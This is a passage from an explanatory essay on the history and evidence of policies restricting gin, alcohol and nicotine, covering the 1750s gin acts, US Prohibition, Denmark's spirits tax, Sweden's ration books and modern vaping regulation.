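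The study covers only one country, 72 years and a few laws. Statistics can show that drinking recovered after an act, but they are much less able to separate causes that arrived together, as several did in the 1750s. Some other scholars still credit the legislation. Cockx and colleagues attribute the fall after 1745 to the gin acts, although the most praised act, passed in 1751, came six years after the peak they identify. In *The gin epidemic*, Abel writes that the 1751 act raised the price of gin and reduced drinking, while Yeomans leaves the question open.

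The drop in the excise figures for 1752 has another possible explanation. Officers charged the duty when distillers made spirits, which could be months before anyone drank them. Distillers who expected a higher duty from July 1751 had reason to produce extra beforehand, which would have raised the figure for 1751 and lowered the one for 1752 even if people drank at a steady rate. Nobody knows how much distillers did this, but they had plenty of warning, since the government had consulted them about the bill.

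### Dear grain, cheap beer and tea

Loxton attributes the fall to the rising cost of grain, not to legislation. Sky History and the University of Victoria attribute it partly to grain prices. Bad harvests could have reduced gin drinking because gin became more expensive to make and poor families had less to spend on it, as bread took more of their budget while wages fell. Sky History adds that landowners had less reason to defend the distillers in Parliament because they could now sell their grain at good prices elsewhere.

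This explanation is weak on timing. These accounts do not date the bad harvests precisely, and the clearest sign of a serious shortage, the ban on distilling grain, came in 1757. A shortage that year cannot explain a drop in 1752, but it can help explain why consumption was so low by 1760.

Hanham adds that brewing was growing quickly and beer was getting cheaper, which would have drawn people from gin to beer, as Hogarth had hoped. But Cockx and colleagues find that beer consumption hardly changed over the period, while spirits consumption fell by 1.6 gallons a head, from 2.2 in 1745 to about 0.6 from 1760. If beer was about a tenth as strong as gin, replacing the alcohol would have taken some 16 extra gallons of beer per person a year. An increase that large should be visible in the figures, unless people brewed much of the beer at home. More likely, most drinkers who gave up gin did not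 replace it with an equal amount of alcohol. Some may have turned to tea, which Cockx and colleagues describe as widely drunk in western Europe by the 1750s.

### The ban on distilling grain

In 1757, after crop failures, Parliament temporarily forbade distillers to make spirits from wheat, barley, malt or any other grain, to save grain for bread. It renewed the ban several times. The Statutes Project's *33 George 2 c.4*, the text of one renewal, dates from 1760. Another renewal, vLex's *Distillation Act 1759*, allowed the king to extend the ban by proclamation if wheat in London rose above 48 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) on two successive market days while Parliament was not sitting. This price condition indicates that the law was not aimed mainly at drunkenness.

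The 1757 ban was a full prohibition, since it made the usual way of producing English gin illegal. Brown describes how malt distillers made raw spirit on an industrial scale and sold it to many smaller firms, which added the flavouring. The ban applied to the malt distillers, who were few and whose output excise officers already measured. Unlike with the near-ban of 1736, Parliament did not have to stop thousands of poor people from selling gin by the glass, or pay their neighbours to inform on them. The ban was also meant to hold down the price of bread, a purpose that poor families could see.

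Distillers petitioned Parliament to let them use grain again under restrictions, or else to compensate them for their losses, according to the novelist Tobias Smollett's history of the period, which Scriptorium reproduces online. The Commons set the petition aside and told the committee to consider adding bran to the list of banned materials, which would close a possible loophole.

How much the ban reduced drinking depends on how much people were drinking just before it, and popular histories disagree about that. According to Difford's Guide, consumption stayed high despite the 1751 act until the ban came in, while Loxton and Sky History write that the craze was almost dead by 1757. Hanham's figures for 1751 and 1752 show that consumption fell after the act, but Warner and colleagues found a rebound, which suggests that the fall did not last. Consumption fell by 6.4 million gallons between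 1751 and 1760. About two-fifths of that drop, 2.6 million gallons, came in the first year, and the rest came between 1752 and 1760, with the ban in force at the end of that period.

The 2.1 million gallons recorded for 1760 are poor evidence for licensing, because distillers were banned from using grain for at least part of that year. The figure doesn't prove that the ban worked perfectly either, since illicit distillers may have used grain that the law reserved for bakers.

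Smollett reports that as the ban on distilling neared its end, Parliament received petitions to continue it or at least to keep wheat out of the stills, including one from merchants, manufacturers and traders in and around London. The Commons ended the ban sooner than planned but added further duties, in a bill whose title included the words "preventing the excessive use of spirituous liquors". Parliament had stopped distilling to save grain for bread, but its stated reason for making spirits more expensive was now to reduce drunkenness.

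Consumption did not return to its old level after the ban. Cockx and colleagues put it at around 0.6 gallons a head from 1760 onwards. The ban alone cannot explain those later years, because distillers were free to use grain again. Higher duties probably helped to hold drinking down, three years of scarce gin may have changed people's habits, and the licensing rules of 1751 were still in force. The evidence does not show how much each contributed. It also does not support the story that a ban failed and regulation then succeeded, because a ban on producers came between the regulation of 1751 and the low consumption of the 1760s.

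### How much harm came from gin

Even if we knew exactly how much people drank, we wouldn't know how much of London's misery gin caused. Abel blames overcrowding and poverty, though he accepts that drinking made things worse. In his account, migrants were arriving faster than London could house them, and employers and politicians believed that exports depended on cheap labour and that workers should therefore stay poor. Gin was easier to blame, partly because people thought of it as foreign, whereas they often regarded drunkenness on English beer with affection.

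Abel also explains why complaints about gin became rarer after 1751, and his explanation does not assume that drinkers' lives had improved much. He argues that victory over France made the upper classes worry less about a weak and undisciplined workforce. Smallpox inoculation and earlier marriage helped the population grow, which eased reformers' fear that the nation was losing people. If he is right, the drop in complaints is weak evidence that harm from gin fell as much.

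Claims about crime need similar care. The alarm of 1751 followed the end of the War of the Austrian Succession in 1748, when many soldiers and sailors returned to civilian life without work. Warner's *Faith in Numbers* lists Douglas Hay's work relating theft in this period to war and dearth, whereas the Commons committee blamed gin.

Yeomans, drawing on Warner, explains that reformers argued from counts of gin sellers, excise records and the bills of mortality, which were published lists of London's deaths. They used these figures mainly to frighten readers and legislators. Without a reliable count of the population, they could not easily calculate how much the average person drank, let alone compare death rates among drinkers and others. In 1751 the clergyman Josiah Tucker published an inquiry into the "benefits and damages" of cheap spirits, but nobody collected the information needed to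 weigh one against the other properly.

The most reasonable view is that gin seriously harmed some people, especially heavy drinkers and their children, but that contemporaries exaggerated how much of London's poverty and crime it caused. If so, the fall in drinking in the 1750s probably improved public health, though by less than the fall in gallons drunk suggests.

### Cheap spirits return

Spirits remained fairly expensive and drinking well below its peak for the rest of the century. In 1825 the government cut the duty sharply. By 1830 members of Parliament were quoting excise figures showing that spirits consumption had doubled, from 12 million to 24 million gallons a year. Some of the increase may have been smuggled or illicit spirits moving into the legal trade, since a lower duty made evasion less profitable. The excise accounts would have recorded those spirits as new drinking.

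Gin's return was also visible in the gin palaces that appeared in London from the 1820s and were at their height in the 1830s. They had plate-glass fronts, gas lighting and huge painted casks, unlike the cellars and stalls that Parliament had tried to close in 1751. Rules about respectable premises did little to limit drinking once the price fell, because sellers could build grand premises and still sell cheap gin by the glass.

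Parliament responded by trying again to move people from spirits to beer. The Beer Act of 1830 abolished the duty on beer, which had brought in about £3 million a year, and let people sell beer without a magistrate's licence. That year the government also raised the duty on spirits by sixpence a gallon. By 1857, according to excise officials' estimates that Yeomans found in the archives, the average person in England and Wales drank 0.582 gallons of British-made spirits a year, close to the level of the 1760s.

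## Alcohol after 1914: an American ban, a Danish tax and a Swedish ration

Between 1914 and 1920 Sweden, Denmark and the United States each tightened control of alcohol. Sweden gave approved adults a booklet that limited how much spirits they could buy in a month. Denmark raised its tax on spirits so much in 1917 that a bottle cost about twelve times as much. The United States banned almost the whole trade. All three countries recorded deaths from drink-related illness, so historians can judge the results much better than they can for eighteenth-century gin.

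The timing complicates the comparison because governments wanted grain and potatoes for food during the First World War, and a shortage of drink reduces drinking regardless of the law.

### What the American law banned

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution took effect in January 1920. It banned making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting "intoxicating" drinks. In the Volstead Act, which enforced the amendment, Congress defined these as drinks with 0.5 per cent alcohol or more.

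The American ban was stricter than many had expected. Brewers had thought moderate-strength beer would stay legal. The historian Jack Blocker, in a 2006 essay reprinted in *Skeptic* as *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, writes that many supporters drank at home themselves and mainly wanted to close the saloons. Earlier state bans had often suited them. Alabama, for example, let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days.

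Drinking itself remained legal, and people could keep alcohol at home for themselves, their families and their guests. Churches could use wine, and doctors could prescribe liquor. Growers could sell grape concentrate, which buyers turned into wine by adding water and letting it ferment. Factories could keep using industrial alcohol, which later became a major source of illegal drink.

The ban destroyed the legal industry. In 1916 the United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer, and ten years later it had none. The number of distilleries fell by 85 per cent, and most of those left made industrial alcohol. Enforcement against illegal sellers was much weaker. The amendment gave both the federal government and the states power to enforce it. The Anti-Saloon League, the main campaign group for the ban, expected state police and courts to do most of the work, so it did not insist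 on a large federal force, but many states did little.

### Estimating illegal drinking

Bootleggers paid no tax and left no sales records, so researchers estimate drinking from its consequences, such as arrests for drunkenness, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis and deaths from cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking often causes. They use years with good sales records to measure how these consequences change with drinking, then apply that relationship to years without such records. If a 10 per cent fall in drinking usually goes with a 5 per cent fall in cirrhosis deaths, for instance, a 20 per cent fall in those deaths suggests that drinking fell by about 40 per cent.

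In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel used death, mental health and crime statistics to estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent over the next several years. Drinking stayed about the same just after repeal in 1933, then returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level over the following decade.

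These figures don't measure how much of the change in drinking the ban caused. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) examines that question. Cirrhosis killed an average of 7.3 people per 100,000 a year from 1920 to 1933, compared with 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. But the death rate had been falling slowly since 1908 and quickly since about 1916, and by 1919 it was already close to its 1920 level. Earlier writers had compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925, so the fall of almost half that they credited to the ban included this earlier decline.

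State bans do not seem to explain the early fall. Thirty-two states had passed one before 1920, but cirrhosis fell most in states that had not, including New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Dills and Miron used figures from all the states to fit an equation that, in simplified form, is:

**this year's cirrhosis rate = ρ × last year's rate + effect of the national ban + effects of state bans, taxes, income, age and social attitudes**

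They measured social attitudes by the cirrhosis rate in Britain, which had a temperance movement but no ban. They estimated ρ at about 0.87, which means that most of one year's rate carries over into the next. The low rate of 1919 would therefore have kept deaths down for some years even without a ban. This carryover also makes a policy's effects build up slowly, so a rule that cut the rate by 0.1 in its first year would eventually cut it by nearly 0.8.

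Dills and Miron then used the equation to simulate what would have happened without the national ban. They concluded that the ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 per cent. Their estimates ranged from a reduction of 30.9 per cent to an increase of 20.8 per cent, depending on which version of the equation they used.

The estimate also depends on which date counts as the start of the ban. Congress stopped distillers from using food crops in August 1917, closed the breweries in September 1918 and banned most sales from July 1919. Dills and Miron doubt that these measures explain much of the early fall, because Congress provided no money to enforce them. They suggest other causes, including a sharp drop in immigration and the influenza epidemic of 1918, which may have killed many people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis. If the wartime measures mattered, the total effect of American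 bans was larger than 10 to 20 per cent.

Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it, perhaps by making alcohol more attractive. In a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, the economist Mark Thornton cites an estimate that people bought about 20 per cent less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14, and argues that drinking would have risen above its old level if the ban had lasted.

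Blocker judges the ban more favourably. Tax records after repeal show that Americans of drinking age drank 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol a year each, less than half the amount before the ban, and consumption did not pass its earlier peak until the early 1970s. He believes that many young people had grown up drinking little or nothing. The Depression could also explain the low figure in the 1930s, since many families had little money for drink, but it cannot explain the 1950s, when Americans were much richer and still drank only about 2 gallons each.

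Repeal offers a better comparison, because counties could choose whether to allow sales again. In *Legalise it*, a VoxEU article, Jacks and colleagues found that infant deaths rose after repeal in counties that allowed alcohol and by a similar amount in neighbouring dry counties, presumably because people crossed the county line to buy it. This suggests that the ban had been protecting some babies even in its last years, when enforcement was weak.

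American drinking almost certainly fell sharply around 1920, and the ban was probably part of the reason. Drinking then rose part of the way back as illegal supply grew. Hall (2010), in *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition*, rejects the claim that the American case shows that alcohol bans always fail, and argues that later partial bans have improved public health with acceptable drawbacks.

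### Why bootleggers preferred spirits

A ban makes strong drink more profitable than weak drink because sellers have to hide their stock, and a gallon of spirits contains about nine times as much alcohol as a gallon of beer.

Suppose a gallon of beer makes ten drinks and a gallon of spirits makes ninety, and every drink costs 10 cents before a ban. If bribes, secret transport and the risk of arrest add a dollar to the cost of each gallon, a drink of beer now costs 20 cents and a drink of spirits about 11. Someone who preferred beer at equal prices may well switch to whiskey.

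Drinking in the 1920s broadly fits this. Beer drinking collapsed, and spirits made up a larger share of the alcohol people drank, after three-quarters of a century of losing ground. But Blocker notes that people still drank a smaller volume of spirits than before the ban. Total drinking therefore fell, even as the ban moved people towards stronger drink.

Wine became more popular under the ban, although it is much weaker than spirits. This was mainly because buyers could lawfully get grape concentrate, the main ingredient, and ferment it at home, so nobody had to smuggle gallons of wine past the police. This suggests that the shift to spirits came from the need to hide drink from the law, and not simply from a change in taste.

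Cirrhosis figures understate the harm of such a shift. Cirrhosis depends mainly on how much alcohol a person drinks over many years, but strong drink also makes it easier to get dangerously drunk in one evening.

### Poisoned alcohol

Under the ban, American bootleggers diverted industrial alcohol on a large scale. Since 1906 the government had exempted this alcohol from the tax on drink if manufacturers "denatured" it by adding substances that made it unpleasant or dangerous to swallow. One was methanol, or wood alcohol, which can cause blindness and death. Bootleggers hired chemists to remove these substances, not always successfully. Officials responded in the late 1920s by requiring more poisonous mixtures, although they knew that people were drinking the alcohol.

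Nobody has a reliable count of deaths from poisoned alcohol. The journalist Deborah Blum, in a 2010 article for Slate, repeated an estimate of at least 10,000 during Prohibition. In a population of about 117 million, that would be roughly 0.6 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If the ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 per cent, it saved between about 0.8 and 1.8 lives per 100,000 a year. Deaths from poisoned alcohol would then have offset between a third and three-quarters of that gain. The comparison is rough, partly because it leaves out other deaths that the ban may have prevented or caused.

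The decision to add poison, and not just the ban, caused some of these deaths. The government could have used foul-tasting additives that did not kill, which would probably have saved lives but would have made diversion more attractive to bootleggers.

### Crime, lost revenue and repeal

Both sides of the argument over the ban were familiar by September 1921, when a British medical weekly published *The Prohibition Issue* (1921). Critics said that violent crime had increased and that anyone who wanted alcohol could still get it, at outrageous prices and in a more harmful form. Supporters pointed out that candidates who favoured the ban kept winning elections and that asylums had fewer patients.

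The critics were right that many people ignored the law. *From Prohibition to Regulation*, a later article on how the United States moved to licensed sale, describes open violation across most of the country and many prison sentences. Smugglers and bootleggers prospered, and drink cases clogged the courts. Blocker argues that the ban did not create organised crime, since organised crime survived repeal. But gangs that grew rich on bootlegging could easily have moved into other trades, so their survival does not show that the ban did little to help them.

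The federal government also lost nearly all its revenue from alcohol. Between 1919 and 1929, revenue from distilled spirits fell from $365 million to less than $13 million, and revenue from beer and other fermented drinks fell from $117 million to almost nothing.

Blocker thinks the timing of repeal does not fit the usual explanation that voters turned against the ban because it had failed. In 1928, after eight years of bootlegging, Americans elected Herbert Hoover, who supported the ban, over Al Smith, who opposed it. They voted for repeal only after the economy had collapsed, when campaigners promised that a legal trade would bring back jobs and tax revenue. This is a good argument that crime alone did not end the ban. But the lost revenue was a direct result of the policy, even if voters cared little about it in good times. The British government had faced a similar problem in 1743, when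 it needed money for a war and gave up its near-ban on gin.

Some Americans also objected to the ban as a loss of freedom, according to a commission quoted in *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*. The strict definition of "intoxicating" probably strengthened this objection. Blocker thinks the ban might have lasted if its supporters had allowed beer and light wine. Denmark's policy was close to that compromise, since it left every drink legal but made spirits extremely expensive.

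### Denmark's tax on spirits

In 1917 the price of a bottle of akvavit, the Danish spirit, rose from about 0.90 kroner to about 11. Beer prices rose much less, and by 1921 the government taxed the weakest beers at a lower rate than ordinary beer. The policy gave people a strong reason to drink less alcohol and choose weaker drinks.

Danish adults drank an average of about ten litres of pure alcohol a year before the war and two litres in 1918, according to Willner's *The Impact of Alcohol Consumption on Excess Male Mortality* (2001). Consumption then settled at three to four litres for the next few decades. Danes also switched mainly from spirits to beer.

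Illness caused by drink fell even more. Kettil Bruun and colleagues reported in *Alcohol Control Policies in Public Health Perspective* (1975) that recorded cases of delirium tremens, a dangerous condition that can affect heavy drinkers who suddenly stop or cut down, fell to a thirteenth of their earlier level within two years. Deaths from chronic alcoholism fell to a sixth. *Impact of Alcohol Policies on Suicidal Behavior*, a 2020 review, reports that suicides also fell, especially among people dependent on alcohol.

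*Alcohol in Greenland 1951–2010* (Aage, 2012) shows from Danish death records that deaths from alcoholic psychosis, alcoholism and alcohol poisoning almost disappeared for most of a century. If Danes had simply moved to illicit supply, as Londoners did after 1736, doctors would have gone on seeing delirium tremens.

The war contributed to the first drop in drinking. Danish output per person fell by 16 per cent between 1914 and 1918, according to 1914-1918-online's *Wartime and Post-war Economies (Denmark)* (2017), and the government allocated scarce goods. Willner attributes the fall in drinking to wartime legal restrictions as well as prices. Moeller (2012), in *The Freedom to Drink and the Freedom to Sell Drink*, notes that drinking was already declining before prices rose and that the economic downturn added to the effect of higher prices.

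After the war, supplies returned and the emergency restrictions ended, but the high tax stayed. Drinking rose only from two litres to three or four. If shortage had been the main cause of the fall, drinking should have gone most of the way back to ten litres. Shortage may explain much of the extra drop in 1918. The tax probably explains much of the long-term fall, though the earlier decline and the weak economy of the 1920s may also have contributed.

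The Danish case also bears on a puzzle about the American ban. Thornton believed that American alcohol prices rose by about 500 per cent. Dills and Miron point out that if drinkers had responded to such a rise as ordinary estimates predict, cirrhosis would have nearly disappeared. They suggest that heavy drinkers may hardly respond to price, or that prices may have risen much less than Thornton thought, because general inflation accounted for part of the increase and bootleggers avoided taxes and regulation.

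The Danish evidence makes the first explanation less likely. Delirium tremens mostly affects very heavy drinkers, and it nearly vanished in Denmark when spirits became twelve times as expensive. Heavy drinkers may ignore a small price rise, but few can afford to drink as much after one that large. The more likely explanation is that the tax raised the price drinkers paid more reliably than the ban did.

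### Sweden's ration books

Before the reform, Swedish shops sold any amount of spirits to almost anyone. *The Alcohol Problem*, a book from the 1920s, complains that the customers included hopeless drunkards and wife-beaters. In 1913 a young doctor, Ivan Bratt, helped set up a company in Stockholm that sold spirits only to people whose age, occupation and conduct it had checked. From 1914 each customer had a booklet called a *motbok*, which a clerk stamped at every purchase.

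The war helped the system to spread. The Absolut Company's *Sweden’s alcohol policy* explains that Sweden could not spare grain and potatoes for distilling, and that the government banned all spirits for part of 1917. Checks on individual buyers became compulsory across the country in 1916, and the booklets were fully in use nationwide by about 1920. Bratt offered them as an alternative to a total ban, which voters narrowly rejected in a 1922 referendum.

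*Konsumtionsfördelning och alkoholskador*, Norström's 1992 article in a Swedish medical journal, reports that the Swedish ration let citizens over 20 buy between one and four litres of spirits a month, depending on marital status, social position and reliability. Officials could reduce or withdraw a ration for drunken behaviour. Married women got no ration, and Time reported that unmarried women could usually buy only one quart every three months.

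Spirits were fairly cheap within the ration. Anyone who wanted more had to buy it in a restaurant or on the black market, where it cost much more. The temperance movement disliked the system because it thought a fixed allowance encouraged people to use all of it. Purchases in 1946 give this complaint some support, since they cluster around 12, 24 and 36 litres a year, or one, two and three litres a month. But some of those buyers may have stopped only because they had reached the limit.

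A committee set up in 1944, on which the temperance movement had considerable influence, recommended ending Sweden's rationing system, and parliament did so in October 1955. Resentment also played a part. *Righteousness or the right to drink?*, a history of the Swedish and Finnish debates, argues that the Swedish rules produced strong pressure for change because they set rations by class and sex.

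The government replaced the booklets with higher taxes, and spirits prices rose by more than 40 per cent between 1955 and 1958. Alcohol became more expensive for moderate drinkers, who had never needed more than their ration, but cheaper for the heaviest drinkers, because the new shop price was still below the restaurant and black-market prices they had been paying.

Norström tested whether heavy drinking increased as a result. He compared surveys of men from 1955, six months before the change, and from 1967. To measure how unevenly the men drank, he divided the standard deviation, a measure of spread, by the average. This ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.24, which means a larger share of men were drinking far more than the average. Purchases of spirits became even more uneven, although the records from the ration years presumably miss what people bought on the black market.

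Between 1954 and 1980 average alcohol consumption in Sweden rose by 34 per cent, and the death rate from cirrhosis among men tripled. The death rate rose much less in other countries with similar growth in drinking. To find out why, Norström ran two sets of projections with the same average consumption. One kept drinking as evenly spread as it had been under the ration, and the other made it as uneven as it was in 1967. The difference between the two accounted for most or all of Sweden's unusually large rise in cirrhosis deaths.

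This is good evidence that the ration had held down the number of very heavy drinkers, although it had done little to limit average drinking. It is not conclusive, because much else changed in 25 years, and Sweden also relaxed its rules on medium-strength beer in the 1950s. Finland offers a partial check because it changed its own, looser version of the system at about the same time. Drunkenness offences doubled in Sweden after the ration books ended but changed little in Finland, as one would expect if the strict Swedish rules had been restraining people and the Finnish ones had not.

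### Taxing by strength and rationing by person

The three policies had very different effects on the prices of small and large amounts of spirits. The table compares the first litre bought in a month with the fifth, because the Swedish limit never exceeded four litres a month.

| | First litre in a month | Fifth litre in a month | Who received most of the extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ban | Bootleg price | Bootleg price | Illegal sellers |
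| Danish tax | Very high price in a shop | Very high price in a shop | The government |
| Swedish ration | Low price with a booklet | Restaurant or black-market price | Restaurants and illegal sellers |

Sweden's ration came closest to restricting people according to the harm they were likely to do themselves. Norström explains that the risk of cirrhosis rises very steeply with the amount a person drinks, so preventing a few people from drinking very heavily can save more lives than persuading everyone to drink slightly less. He expects a general reduction to do more good for problems at work or at home, which are less concentrated among heavy drinkers. A ration would therefore be better than a tax at preventing deaths from liver disease, but a tax would do more to reduce the everyday harm that many moderate drinkers cause.

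A ration is also much harder to run. Sweden had to identify every buyer, record every purchase and stop people from selling their allowance to others. Officials also had to decide how much each person deserved, and their decisions reflected the prejudices of the time. A tax requires none of this, but it hits the poor harder than the rich and makes moderate drinkers pay for a problem that others mostly cause.

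Another advantage of taxing by strength over the American ban was that it made a drink of spirits expensive compared with a drink of beer, while bootlegging made it cheap. Danes who still wanted a drink could legally buy a weaker one, whereas Americans could legally buy only beer with almost no alcohol. This probably helps explain why Denmark could raise the price of spirits by about as much as the English near-ban of 1736 would have done and still keep most of the trade legal. Denmark also had a modern tax service and began the policy in a wartime emergency, when people were used to scarcity.

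The Danish tax lost much of its effect when wages rose faster than the price of alcohol. In the 1940s an hour's average pay bought about 10 centilitres of akvavit, and by 1975 it bought 40. Over the same period consumption rose from about 2.5 litres of pure alcohol per person a year to more than 9, and delirium tremens became more than ten times as common.

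## Nicotine: safer substitutes, youth uptake and illegal sales

Nicotine is the strongest case for harm reduction by substitution. It keeps people smoking, but most of the disease comes from the smoke, which carries tar, carbon monoxide and dozens of chemicals that cause cancer. Smoking kills around 75,000 people a year in the UK, according to the NHS guide *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024). A product that delivers nicotine without burning tobacco can satisfy much of the craving at a fraction of the risk. Substitution offered less to a Dane who gave up akvavit for beer in 1917, because beer still contained alcohol, the substance that damaged drinkers' livers.

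Nicotine is still addictive, and it may harm the developing brain. A product that helps a smoker give up cigarettes can therefore also addict a teenager who would never have smoked.

### Snus in Sweden

Snus is moist ground tobacco that users tuck under the upper lip. The European Union banned its sale in 1992, and Sweden won an exemption when it joined in 1995. By then many Swedish men had switched from cigarettes to snus. About one Swedish adult in twenty now smokes every day, roughly half the rate in Denmark or Finland. Swedish men have the lowest lung cancer death rate in the EU, about half the Danish rate.

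Differences between the sexes suggest that snus helped. Swedish women seldom used it until recently, and their lung cancer rates are much nearer the European average than men's. But Swedish men also smoked fewer cigarettes than many other Europeans before snus became popular again, and Sweden restricted tobacco in other ways. Snus probably explains a good part of the Swedish advantage, but national figures cannot show how much.

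### Trials of e-cigarettes

The evidence for e-cigarettes, or vapes, is stronger because researchers have run randomised trials. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, updated its review *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* in August 2026. The review covers 80 studies with 29,861 adult smokers.

CED Clinic's *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation* gives pooled results from eleven trials, with 4,114 people, that compared nicotine vapes with nicotine replacement such as patches or gum. Smokers who received vapes were about 1.6 times as likely to have stopped smoking at six months or later (risk ratio 1.61, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.23 to 2.12). About 6 in 100 people quit with nicotine replacement, so the ratio implies nearly 10 in 100 with vapes, with a confidence interval of 7 to 13. About 5 in 100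 quit with only counselling or no help.

Vapes work better than the usual aids, but about 90 of every 100 smokers who try them in a trial go on smoking. Darush Attar-Zadeh, a pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds*, points out that the trials do not show that vapes beat a patch combined with a faster-acting product and good counselling. Many people who switch also stay dependent on nicotine. In the previous version of the review, Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025), 54 per cent of people who used vapes to stop smoking were still vaping at six months.

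The trials tested regulated products on adults who already smoked. They cannot show what happens when shops sell vapes to everyone.

### The American surge

In the United States, vapes spread fastest among teenagers who did not smoke. The best-known brand, Juul, used nicotine salts, which make a strong dose easier to inhale. Its pods contained about 59 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre, nearly three times the British limit of 20.

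Chen, Jimenez-Mendoza and colleagues (2026) analysed Monitoring the Future, a large annual school survey, in *Trends in exclusive and dual cigarette and electronic cigarette use*. The table shows their figures for final-year high school pupils, who are mostly 17 or 18.

| In the past 30 days | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaped nicotine | 11.3% | 25.4% | 14.7% |
| Vaped on 10 or more days | 3.9% | 14.0% | 8.6% |
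| Vaped but did not smoke | 7.1% | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Smoked cigarettes | 9.5% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Between 2017 and 2019 teenage vaping rose by 14.1 percentage points while teenage smoking fell by 4.1. Vapes are unlikely to have caused the whole fall in smoking, because teenage smoking had been falling since the 1990s. Even if they did, the number of teenagers who vaped rose by more than three for each teenager diverted from cigarettes.

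In December 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco and vapes from 18 to 21. Early in 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began acting against vaping cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. Over the next five years, vaping among final-year pupils fell by about two-fifths.

The restrictions probably helped, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other events. Chen and colleagues mention an outbreak of serious lung injuries among people who vaped, which frightened many users in 2019, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which closed schools. The timing also makes the effect harder to judge, because vaping still stood at 20.9 per cent in 2022 and more than half of the fall came in the next two years. Researchers also lack an obvious American comparison group because the rules were national.

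The flavour rule covered cartridges but not disposable vapes, so manufacturers and users moved to disposables, much as London's gin sellers left out the flavouring to escape the act of 1729. *Nicotine and tobacco product use among US middle and high school students* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 66.7 per cent of pupils who vaped in 2025 mainly used disposables, up from 55.8 per cent a year earlier. Nine in ten used flavours. *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) reports that manufacturers keep introducing new brands and flavours in violation of federal rules.

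Still, far fewer teenagers vape than in 2019. In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which covers pupils aged about 11 to 18, the share of high school pupils who vaped fell from 27.5 per cent in 2019 to 7.1 per cent in 2025. Across all ages in the survey, the share was 5.9 per cent in 2024 and 5.2 per cent in 2025, a difference that could be chance. Only 29.7 per cent of the sampled pupils took part in 2025, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The 2025 results for older teenagers from Monitoring the Future are less encouraging. According to the Partnership to End Addiction, an American charity, they show that vaping was stable but that 22 per cent of final-year pupils had used some form of nicotine in the past month, up from 2024.

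Teenagers who still vape tend to do it more often than vapers did in the past. Glantz (2026), in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA's permissive policy*, calculates that 35.4 per cent of young people who vaped in 2025 did so daily, compared with 9.4 per cent in 2014. Sun and colleagues get 27.0 per cent for 2025 from the same survey. Both find heavy use among the remaining vapers, but this may only mean that occasional users stopped first. In the table, the share of vapers who vaped on ten or more days rose slightly between 2019 and 2024, but the number of such pupils fell by more than a third.

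Some teenagers may also be moving to other products. Glantz finds that use of nicotine pouches, which go under the lip like snus but contain no tobacco leaf, rose from 0.8 per cent in 2021 to 1.7 per cent in 2025. This rise is much smaller than the fall in vaping. ABC News' *How parents can talk to their kids about vaping* (2026) reported in June that the FDA has begun to allow some flavoured vapes. The 2025 surveys came too early to measure the effect.

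### Weighing smokers against children

The formula for total harm gives the number of new young users who would cancel the benefit of one smoker switching. Suppose a year of smoking does 1 unit of harm and a year of vaping does 0.1, an invented figure because nobody yet knows the long-term risk of vaping. A smoker who switches completely then saves 0.9 units a year, and a teenager who starts vaping instead of using nothing adds 0.1, so nine new teenage vapers would cancel that saving.

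The number of new teenage vapers it takes to cancel out one smoker switching to vaping depends heavily on the assumptions. If vaping does a third of the harm of smoking, the number is two. If vaping does a tenth of the harm but also leads one in ten of the teenagers to smoke, each new vaper adds an average of 0.19 units of harm, where smoking counts as one unit, and the number is about five. A smoker who vapes but keeps smoking also avoids much less harm than the 0.9 units avoided by switching completely.

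People who give extra weight to harm to children would accept even fewer new young users. Others would give more weight to harm to smokers, which is more certain and comes sooner. A good policy would avoid much of this trade-off by getting vapes to smokers while keeping them from children. Australia and Britain have tried this in very different ways.

### Australia and Britain

Since 2024 Australia has allowed only pharmacies to sell vapes. According to Clearing the Air's *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026), adults can buy them without a prescription after talking to a pharmacist. They can buy only a month's supply at a time, in mint, menthol or tobacco flavour, with at most 20 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre.

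Britain lets ordinary shops sell vapes to adults. The NHS tells smokers that vaping is less harmful than smoking and can help them quit, and in 2023 the government announced free starter kits for up to a million smokers in England. Britain banned disposable vapes in June 2025, partly because children liked them.

New Zealand also allows regulated retail sale and has done so since 2020. The table uses national surveys that Chapman (2026) compiled in *Australian smoking and vaping rates fall yet again* to defend the Australian approach.

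| | Where adults can lawfully buy vapes | Smoke | Vape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2025 (age 14+) | Pharmacies | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Great Britain, 2024 (age 16+) | Shops | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| New Zealand, 2024/25 (age 15+) | Shops | 8.3% | 13.8% |

Australia has the lowest rates of both smoking and vaping, but the differences in smoking are too small to support firm conclusions. Chapman's own list includes two surveys of England, a year apart, that put smoking at 10.4 and 14.6 per cent. The gap in vaping is larger and is consistent with vapes being easier to buy in the other countries.

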